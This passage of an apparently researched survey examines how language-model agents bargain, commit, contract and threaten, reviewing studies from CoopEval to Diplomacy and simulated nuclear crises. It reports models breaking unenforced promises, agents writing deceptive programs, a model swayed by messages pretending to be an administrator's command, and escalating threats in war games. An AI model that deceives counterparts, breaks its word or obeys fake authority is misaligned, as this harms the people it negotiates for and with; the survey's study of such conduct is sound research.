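This has the same structure as the 7/3 game, with rigidity in place of commitment. If neither developer knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each releases a rigid agent a third of the time. The agents then deadlock one time in nine, and the developers expect about 2.67 and 1.33 units instead of the 3 and 1.5 they would get from two flexible agents.

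Training is therefore a way to commit early. The developer fixes the agent's policy before it meets its counterpart, and the agent cannot reconsider when a negotiation goes badly. The agent doesn't have to announce that it is rigid, because a flexible partner will discover this during play and adapt. But a developer who wants to influence which agent the other developer builds has to reveal its own choice before the other agent is trained. Two developers who work in secret cannot influence each other's choice, which puts them in the position of Schelling's letter writers.

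The commitment is also incomplete, because a developer can retrain or replace an agent that keeps failing. Stastny and colleagues point out that developers who fear deadlock have a reason to make their agents accept more than one norm. That incentive is stronger for developers who expect their agents to meet many rigid agents.

### Language models from different developers

This study appears to have had little direct follow-up with reinforcement learners. More recent cross-play experiments on bargaining mostly use language models, which differ in that two copies of the same model have usually not trained together on the game. The copies share habits, but they have no learned convention for which of them should give way.

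This may be why Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found nearly the opposite pattern. In their game, two models discuss how to use a shared pool of resources and then choose their purchases simultaneously. If together they ask for more than the pool contains, neither gets anything that round. Where the models' interests conflicted most, they asked for too much in 30.0% of rounds between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7% between two copies of GPT-5 mini, but in only 10.6% when the two models played each other. In the other two mixed pairings, the models also asked for too much less often than either did when playing a copy of itself.

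The result doesn't show that language models are immune to normative disagreement. Yao and colleagues gave both players equally valuable opportunities and designed the game so that the best joint outcome could favour either one, which left the models with less to disagree about in principle. Failed rounds could result from confusion about the plan as well as from a refusal to give way.

Separately trained models may also share a convention without having agreed on it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired four older open models in a 50-round game in which both players had to choose the same event. Opera gave player A 2 points and player B 1, and football gave the reverse. When the models simply named a choice, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, whichever model was player B. Always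 choosing opera would give A 100 points and B 50, while taking turns would give each 75.

The prompt also listed opera first, so the models may have been following the order of the options rather than deferring to player A. Either way, the habit prevented deadlock. But when the researchers had copies of the same model reason before choosing, player B began to press for football and coordination got worse.

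Cross-play can also reveal aggression that is hard to see in self-play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 1,440 supply-contract negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, all of which ended in agreement. Gemini's opening offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. When two copies of Gemini negotiated, these demands offset each other and the buyer got 53.9%, which could be mistaken for a fair convention. Against the other models, Gemini got 66.7% as a buyer. The offers were not binding, so a model could open aggressively and still back down before the deal was lost.

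### Choosing a delegate

People who use language models to bargain can get a rigid agent by choosing a model or writing a prompt, without training one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* varied how patient the prompt told an agent to be, while keeping the user's actual loss from delay the same. When the user lost 30% of a deal's value with each round of delay, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if the prompt told them the loss was only 10%. When the actual loss was 10%, five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt made them less patient than the user. Exaggerating the user's patience can therefore help, but not for every model or in every role. The paper kept the other side's instructions fixed, so it did not test what happens when both users exaggerate.

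In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 negotiations between driving agents ended without agreement. Agents with fairness-oriented objectives generally reached agreement more often than pairs of aggressive agents.

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, treat the choice of model as itself a game. They had ten open models play one another in five games, including Chicken. Models from the same family could behave very differently. In Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 did not swerve in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always swerved. The 8-billion version had the lowest Chicken score of the ten models, at 69.6 out of 100, and the 3-billion version the highest, at 87.5.

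An aggressive delegate may still be a good choice despite this result. A driver who won't swerve gains only if the other driver knows this or can learn it, and Mammadli and colleagues ruled out both. The players never found out which model they were facing, and each matchup lasted a single round. In longer games, a selection program chose a new model every round, but the models remembered nothing from earlier rounds. To use the 8-billion version as a commitment device, a user would have to show the other side which model was playing and give up the option of replacing it, because a user who could switch models at any time would have trouble convincing anyone that their delegate would never swerve.

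## Language models offered enforceable agreements

If the environment enforces agents' commitments, users no longer have to convince anyone that they will keep their delegate. Researchers have offered language models enforceable contracts, mediators, votes and programs. Most of these devices require everyone's consent, but some let part of a group agree at the expense of the rest. In one study, each agent could bind itself alone.

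### Contracts that treat every player alike

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the same lower number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.

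The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times.

When contracts were available, each model proposed a payment for every possible action. For example, a contract might require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. The models then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most votes took effect only if every player signed it. When mediators were available, players could delegate their moves to one, and the models proposed and voted on the rule it would follow in the same way. A good rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.

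On the scale in the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common over 1,000 steps.

| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
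| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory doesn't guarantee gains like these. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but universal defection remains one too, because signing a contract changes nothing if the other player refuses every contract. In practice, the models mostly reached the cooperative equilibrium. One well-designed proposal was often enough, because every player could vote for it. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

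### Why some models earned more than the cooperative payoff

The gains from contracts were uneven across models. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it, both more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.83, Qwen3-30B 0.78, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45.

These contracts left little to bargain over, so it is doubtful that Gemini drove a harder bargain. Payments could depend on players' actions but not on their identities. When everyone cooperates, the payments therefore cancel out, and a proposer cannot give itself a larger share. A player can earn more than the cooperative payoff only if the players act differently from one another.

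In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Without a contract, a model can therefore earn more by defecting against a cooperative partner. If both players sign a contract that transfers 5 points from a defector to the other player, a lone defector ends up with −2 and its partner with 5. GPT-4o might plausibly make this mistake, because Tewolde and colleagues saw it work out which action was best in games without contracts and then choose at random to stay unpredictable.

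Claude's low average comes mostly from the public goods game, where it earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. The standard error was 0.62, so a few bad games could account for much of the shortfall. In the other three games, Claude averaged about 0.85 on the common scale.

Selection removed nearly all these differences. As the models that broke contracts became rare, those that remained mostly signed and cooperated, their payments cancelled out, and the average score rose to almost exactly 1. This equality came from the form of the contract and is weak evidence about whether the models value fairness. When GPT-5.2 classified the reasons models gave for their decisions, self-interest was among the most common, and dislike of inequality almost never appeared.

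The benchmark also leaves out unilateral commitment. Tewolde and colleagues note that letting one player commit first would not solve these dilemmas, because the other would still do best to defect. They also cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises of side payments do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are good reasons to require consent in a study of cooperation, but the requirement meant that the models could not race to commit first.

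### Bargaining over squares and points

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gave models more to bargain over. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players called Red and Blue cross a 16-square board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over. Otherwise, the player gets nothing.

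Both players can reach the goal alone on some boards, and neither can on others. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach it alone but Blue needs at least one red chip, so Red has the stronger bargaining position. In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

Before the game starts, the players have eight turns to negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues tested three types:

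- A tile contract lists the squares that each player will pay for when the other moves onto them. The program transfers the chips automatically.
- A natural-language contract covers the same kind of deal, but the negotiation itself serves as the contract. Another language model reads it and decides whether it covers each move.
- A point contract states how many points, up to 20, each player will give the other on reaching the goal.

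Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself. Their instructions were to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. They accepted contracts 86% of the time on average, though Haiku did so only 67% of the time.

Tile contracts mainly helped the weaker player. On asymmetric boards, Blue's average reward was 68% higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. Of these contracts, 49% assigned the same number of squares to each player. Point contracts were much less even. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive points from the other, and for the two Qwen models the figure was 74%.

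### What counts as a one-sided deal

Splitting the squares equally does not necessarily split the gains equally. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in six moves, and Blue can do so if Red pays for one square. The table shows what each would earn under several agreements.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 70 | 0 |
| Each pays for one of the other's squares | 70 | 70 |
| Red pays for one square and gets nothing back | 65 | 75 |
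| Red pays for one square and Blue gives 18 points | 83 | 57 |
| Equal division of the surplus | 105 | 35 |

Cooperation creates a surplus of 70 points. If each player pays for one square, they finish with equal scores, but Blue gets the entire surplus. This may explain why tile contracts helped Red so little. Only 6% of asymmetric boards with tile contracts, and 10% with point contracts, ended with both players scoring more than they could have alone.

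The fourth row uses the terms that two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed on in one of the published negotiations. Red opened by demanding 20 points and offering none, and settled for 18. Wyse and colleagues present this as a success for an aggressive approach. If Red has to pay for only one square, however, Blue still keeps 57 of the 70 points of surplus, even though the contract looks extremely one-sided. Because the rules cap the transfer at 20 points, even the harshest point contract would leave Blue with most of the gains.

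Red used its position to some extent. Wyse and colleagues had another model classify the tactics in each negotiation. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on an asymmetric board, it secured an average of 7.4 more points than it promised to give, only slightly more than the 5 points it loses by paying for a single square. Red might have got similar terms without an ultimatum, so the figure doesn't show how much the ultimatum contributed. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's positions, Red averaged a net 12.9 points across all its point contracts on asymmetric boards.

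When neither copy could see the other's position, this fell to 5.1 points. The stronger player may have asked for less because it lacked information about how badly the other needed help.

Tactics that threatened a breakdown worked only on some boards. Appealing to the shortage of time brought an average net gain of 1.3 points on boards where each player needed the other, but was usually followed by a net loss on asymmetric boards. None of these statements bound the speaker. In one negotiation, a copy of Haiku demanded 18 points, then conceded step by step until the two sides settled on 10 and 13.

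Red always opened the negotiations, which may also have helped it. Even on boards where the two players were in similar positions, Red secured about 60% of the points in point contracts. This fits the theory that proposers have an advantage, but Red's was far smaller than theory predicts for a player who can make a single final offer. Blue could make a counteroffer, and both players could still trade in the ordinary way if negotiations failed.

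Most of these results come from one game per board for each model, although Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times and found the same overall pattern. The main results also come from self-play, which can hide how aggressive a model is.

### What enforcement adds

In a smaller set of games, Wyse and colleagues paired different models on boards where each player needed the other. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points against Qwen3-30B when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. Qwen kept only 6 of the 133 promises it made across both move orders. With tile contracts, GPT-4.1 averaged 54.0 and 48.5 points, respectively.

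Point contracts did not help, leaving GPT-4.1 with 0.1 and 3.9 points. They reward a player if its partner reaches the goal, but they do not force the player to pay for the moves it promised to cover. An enforceable contract therefore protects a player only if it covers the step where the partner would cheat.

Natural-language contracts could leave players worse off than having no contract. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with tile contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to trade for the rest. With natural-language contracts they traded less, and when they declined to trade they usually said that the contract made it unnecessary. These players failed because they relied too much on an incomplete agreement,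 not because they were holding out for better terms.

Models seem to need enforcement even for agreements they negotiated themselves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that current models break contracts when it is convenient. Forbidding breaches in the prompt and giving models an incentive to comply through repeated play both reduced breaches, but often substantially reduced the value the models got from the contract. The models also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple rule that made gradual concessions.

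Enforcement may not be enough if the parties can rewrite the contract. In a hold-up problem, one side makes an investment it cannot recover, and the other then demands better terms. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that a renegotiable contract option did not solve this problem. The agents' investment decisions were closer to the equilibrium prediction than people's were. The option's weakness resembles that of the bet in Schelling's house-buying example, where the seller can pay to have the buyer released from it.

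### A failed vote is not always a deadlock

In the contract experiments above, models could make proposals or counteroffers before anything became final. Ali (2026) studied a harsher procedure in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Three copies of a model each represented a different group, with instructions to get the best payoff for that group. One copy publicly requested a plan, and another then chose the only plan that would go to a vote. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

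One game offered these plans:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer chose the plan that would give its own group 77 points. The requesting representative would have lost 9 points under that plan, so it voted no, and the proposer's group got 41. The other compromise would have given the proposer's group 57 and left everyone better off.

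Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games with this structure. In each, Ali ran two copies of the proposer with the same information, including a reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. Ali also showed one copy the last column of the table, which counts the groups that would gain. Without the counts, 6 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone, compared with 31 with the counts.

Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone. The other 83 plans would have reduced the requesting group's points, and its representative voted against all of them.

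These failures leave everyone with their disagreement payoffs, as deadlock does, but for a different reason. In a deadlock between rival commitments, either side could get something by giving way, whereas the representative who voted no in Ali's games would have been worse off voting yes. It hadn't demanded more than its fair share, and it had already asked for a plan that would have helped everyone. The proposer was free to choose another plan but chose one that had no realistic chance of passing.

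The effect of the counts supports this interpretation. They did not change anyone's payoffs or ability to commit, but they helped the proposer find a deal that the others would accept. Even with the counts, the proposer was not a good negotiator, because it offered a plan that benefited everyone only about half the time. Choosing at random would have done as well, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

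A self-interested proposer who understood the vote should always have chosen the compromise better for its own group. With the counts, the proposer chose that plan 14 times and the requesting group's favourite 17 times. So even when it found an acceptable deal, it often did not use its advantage. The experiment used one model in all three roles and doesn't show what would happen if the proposer could revise a rejected offer.

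### Agreements at someone else's expense

Ali also used GPT-4.1 to compare unanimity with majority rule. The groups' interests conflicted in 12 games, each played under two message conditions. In these games, majority rule passed 15 of 24 plans, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity passed only two plans, and both benefited everyone.

The majority deals resemble the alliances that reinforcement learners formed in Gifting. Requiring unanimity protected the minority, but GPT-4.1 rarely found a plan that all three groups would accept. The proposers put the available compromise to a vote in only 2 of 24 cases.

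*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of older models, also let some players make agreements that others could not join. The study received funding from Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research organisation. The researchers fixed the form of each contract, and the models chose only the size of the penalty. In the main experiments, GPT-4 played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and Harvest, in which four players collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The Harvest contract fined players for picking apples where few were left.

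Total rewards rose by 40% in the public goods game and by about 33% in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yan and colleagues report that each player's reward tripled from 10 to 30. That figure is hard to reconcile with the payoffs in their sample prompt, which give each player only 20 for mutual cooperation. An increase is believable, but its size is uncertain.

The most relevant experiment gave contracts to only two of the four players in Harvest. These two earned an average of 1.43 units more per game than the others. The players without contracts responded by picking apples more aggressively, whether or not they knew about the contracts, and the advantage shrank over time. Total rewards were 11.84, higher than the 10.32 when nobody had contracts but lower than the 13.72 when everyone did.

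An agreement between two players can therefore act like a commitment towards the rest of the group, who cannot refuse it. But Yan and colleagues ran each version of Harvest only five times, and the contracts restrained the signers without allowing them to threaten the other players.

Some models also accepted contracts that hurt them. GPT-4 agreed to restrictions on picking apples and then paid penalties for breaking them, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 refused contracts more often. Flashbots' *FRP-38*, a summary of the project, describes GPT-4's behaviour as pro-social. Poor planning could also explain it, since a model that wanted to help the group would presumably have kept the agreement.

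The models performed worse when they could also choose their contract partners and how long an agreement would last. They had trouble using these additional options, although a wider choice of contracts should help in theory.

### Programs that read each other

Unlike the devices described so far, open-source games let a single agent bind itself before anyone else agrees. Players submit programs that read each other's code and then play on their behalf, like the devices in Kalai and colleagues' theorem.

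A program might be written to cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that two such programs can sustain cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

To make commitments like this, a model has to understand other programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this by asking models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and gave the programs uninformative class names, and 84% of the time when they also scrambled the remaining names. This test measures whether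 a model can recognise a friendly program, which is easier than working out how a program would respond to a threat.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game over ten matches of ten rounds each. After each match, the agents could study their opponent's last program and write a new one. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception when it helped.

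This design allows aggressive commitments. In the researchers' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose A's program will defect in three of the ten rounds and cooperate in the rest, but only if B's program is written to cooperate throughout. If B accepts, A gets 36 points and B gets 21. If B refuses and both defect in every round, each gets 10. B therefore has a reason to accept, although it would get 30 points if both always cooperated.

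The agents tried to exploit each other. Agents permitted to deceive made the most attempts and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. Every type of agent earned the most against cooperative agents, which lost some of their payoff to the others but were not heavily exploited.

The agents' programs also analysed each other's code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move. These rules work well in a ten-round match because a program can respond to what its opponent has already done. A single round of the 7/3 game would have no earlier moves to respond to, so reading the code might matter much more.

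Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over. The Coin Game result is less reassuring than CoopEval's, where selection pushed agents towards full cooperation under every simulated mechanism. Enforced contracts removed the reward for defecting, whereas agents using open-source programs had to design their own way to discourage it.

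A program also bound its author for only one match of ten rounds. Both agents submitted their programs at the same time, so neither could publish first and force the other to adapt within that match. An agent could have kept an aggressive program unchanged from match to match until its opponent gave way, as opponent-shaping agents do, but the instructions did not suggest this.

### What each design made possible

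The table compares the outcomes that the rules allowed with those that appeared.

| Design | Whose consent it required | Outcomes the rules allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoopEval contracts and mediators | Everyone's | Mutual cooperation on equal terms, or mutual defection | Mostly cooperation |
| CT-Bench contracts | Both players' | Even or one-sided terms, or no contract | Many even tile contracts and many one-sided point contracts |
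| One offer under unanimity | Everyone's | A deal that helps everyone, or the fallback | Mostly the fallback, unless the proposer saw the counts |
| One offer under majority rule | Two of three groups' | A deal that helps everyone or hurts one group, or the fallback | Mostly deals that hurt one group |
| Harvest contracts for two of four players | The two players' | Shared restraint and an advantage over the others | Both, though the advantage shrank |
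| Open-source programs | Nobody's | Aggressive commitment, a fair convention or deadlock | Reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with some exploitation |

The even tile contracts in CT-Bench are the best evidence for a fair convention, because the models could have chosen other terms. But the models may have settled on equal numbers because they were easy to agree on, and these contracts gave the stronger player little or nothing. The clearest aggressive demands came in the point contracts, which took effect only if the weaker player accepted them.

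Only the open-source games allowed agents to bind themselves to incompatible demands and deadlock. These games also had an obvious fair solution, since both players were in identical positions and could cooperate every round. None of these studies combined a unilateral commitment device with a game like the 7/3 problem.

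## Language models making and facing threats and promises without enforcement

In many bargaining experiments, a language model can announce a plan, make a promise or issue a threat, and then act as it likes. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Cheap talk can still partly serve as a commitment device if speakers usually keep their word, or if listeners believe them regardless.

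### When words might be enough

Suppose A and B are playing the Nash demand game over ten units, and A announces that it will demand 7. If B believes this, B does best to demand 3, and A then does best to demand 7 as announced, even without enforcement. But A would like B to demand only 3 whatever A intends to do, so B can't infer A's intentions from the announcement. B can also announce that it will demand 7.

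Promises and threats are often even weaker, because the speaker may do better by not carrying them out. A binding device removes this later choice, so experiments with unenforced talk cannot show whether a model would bind itself if it could, or what it would commit to. A model that breaks its promises in a Prisoner's Dilemma might still stick to an announced demand for 7, because it would gain by sticking to that demand.

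Findings about how a model responds to what other players say carry over better to games with commitment devices. A listener convinced that a demand is final faces much the same choice whether the demand is guaranteed by the speaker's code or only by the speaker's reputation.

### Promises in one-shot games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine language models keep promises that nothing enforces. Each prompt gave a model the rules of one of six games and every player's public announcement, including the model's own, then asked for its actual move. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same situations, and they tested every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for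 Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Not all of these departures were betrayals. In a game called Weakest Link, each player pays for its own effort, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. If a player announces an effort of 5 and then sees that someone else announced 2, it can cut its effort to 2 without hurting anybody. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the departures by how they affected the player and the group, assuming everyone else kept their word. The last column shows how often models made each kind of departure when the game allowed it.

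| Kind of departure | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Models differ widely around the average rate of selfish departures. In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens and announces how many it will contribute. With three players, each contributed token returns only half a token to its contributor, so a player who cares only about its own payout should contribute nothing. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of these scenarios, or five out of six. It had promised to contribute something in exactly that share of scenarios, so it apparently never contributed. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in this game.

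Qwen3-30B's record may not reflect honesty, though, because the model may simply have repeated whatever action the prompt gave as its announcement. In about four-fifths of Weakest Link scenarios, it passed up a harmless and profitable departure from its announced action.

The game closest to Chicken is the Volunteer's Dilemma. If at least one player volunteers, volunteers get nothing and the others get $1 each. If nobody does, everyone loses $5. The published rates for three players imply that GPT-5-mini disregarded its own announcement and volunteered only if neither of the other players had announced that they would.

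Against such a player, saying "I won't volunteer" works as well as a binding commitment. But if three copies of GPT-5-mini all announced that they would volunteer, and each then behaved as it did in the experiment, each would count on the other two and decline, and all three would lose $5. This would look like deadlock to an observer who saw only the payoffs, even though nobody had made an aggressive demand. It didn't happen in the experiment because only one player at a time was a language model.

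Qwen3-235B, by contrast, kept to its announcement every time in the three-player version, even when nobody had offered to volunteer. Two such players could reach the usual deadlock, in which each sticks to a refusal it would do better to drop.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases where they had broken a promise. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no sign that the model knew it was breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the models mainly pursued payoffs without reflection rather than deceiving deliberately. This is plausible, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model might have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

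The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout, and nobody could punish a broken promise. The models had not chosen their promises, either. The researchers argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break one of its own too. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a model free to choose its announcement might have announced what it was going to do anyway.

### Promises in Diplomacy

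In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), language models played the seven-player board game Diplomacy and made their own promises in ordinary prose. The researchers tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between.

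The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic disadvantage of each promise and broke those that would have restricted them most.

Mistakes in writing orders could produce the same pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written order for the right unit. In the researchers' benchmark games, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of models' orders, and models had particular trouble with support orders. Since the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes. The judging was also only moderately reliable. In a check on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time.

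In this game, unlike in the one-shot games, a betrayed neighbour could retaliate on later turns. Yet these models broke promises far more often than Kramár and colleagues' calculating contract-breakers, which were tuned for play against agents that punished breaches and kept nearly all their agreements. This may be because nobody had programmed the models' opponents to punish a breach.

Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily words alone could change a model's attitude. Mistral-Small played six countries that all regarded Turkey as an enemy, and various models, playing Turkey, tried to win them over. Messages that pretended to be an administrator's command worked 31% of the time and lies worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had little success. A player this easy to influence might also yield to a commitment that doesn't exist, but the researchers measured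 changes in its stated attitude, not whether it made any concessions.

### Signals and threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a leader announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation gave each option a value that the models did not see, such as 40 for military exercises, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

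Overall, GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75.3% of the time, Claude's 71.7% and Gemini's 50.0%. When they didn't match, Claude more often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 more often held back. Payne breaks the figures down by level of escalation only for Claude.

| Value of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Fell short of its signal | Went further than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
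| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy in which Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In the overall figures, an action matched its signal if their values were within 50 points of each other. At the bottom of the ladder, a leader could therefore announce border incursions (50), order deep strikes on enemy installations (90), and still count as consistent. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring options were at least 75 points apart, so going one step further counted as a mismatch. If the breakdown by level used the same rule, Claude would look less reliable at high levels even if it missed its signal by one step at every level.

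The table also groups turns by the action Claude took. Many more options rank below a nuclear strike than above it, so an extreme action would usually exceed the signal even if signals and actions were unrelated. A table grouped by signal would better show how far an opponent could trust what Claude announced.

The program also simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, without telling the opponent. Such an accident explains the gap between signal and action in one of Payne's main examples of a model exploiting its reputation. After many turns of restraint, GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, but the program changed its action to all-out nuclear war.

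#### Did the threats work?

The signals could have influenced the opponent's choice in the same turn only if the opponent saw them before choosing. One passage of the paper describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but in the detailed account, each side learns of the other's signal only on the next turn. If the detailed account is correct, the signals could build a reputation but could not affect the opponent's choice in the same turn, as an announced demand can.

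Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the turn after 27% of them. The threats may have influenced opponents, but to tell, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated in similar positions without a threat.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made only 34 and followed through more consistently. Opponents noted this difference when discussing each other's credibility, but in these games a better record did not make threats noticeably more effective. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

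#### How much the scenarios contributed

The models could clearly reason about commitment. Payne found explicit reasoning about it in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool, much as Schelling might have recommended. But the prompts asked every model to assess both sides' credibility each turn, and described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, so these results don't show how often the models would reason about commitment without such prompting.

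The scenarios also gave the models strong reasons to escalate. In one, the models were told that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another that survival depended on striking first. Above all, the rules awarded territory to whichever side chose the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, but a concession would have given territory to the opponent and brought nothing in return.

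GPT-5.2's escalation had a median peak of 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

More fundamentally, the players in Payne's simulation had almost nothing to gain by agreeing, because one side's territorial gain was the other's loss and the only shared benefit was avoiding mutual destruction. A model that escalated relentlessly there might behave differently in the 7/3 game, where deadlock leaves the players worse off and a fair division is available.

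### Making threats less harmful

A bargainer can also prepare for threats in advance, for example by binding itself never to give in, but this can be disastrous if the other side has bound itself too. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) studies surrogate goals as a safer alternative.

In one example, an AI agent makes decisions for Bob, who owns a business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, an additional goal meant to draw threats away from what he really cares about. He would instruct it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice could then get the same result by threatening to burn the money.

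Suppose Bob would lose 5 units by leaving the market and 20 from the advertisements, and his agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time.

| Alice's threat | Bob's loss if his agent gives in | Bob's loss if it refuses and Alice carries out the threat | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To run the advertisements | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| To burn the money | 5 | 0 | 3 |

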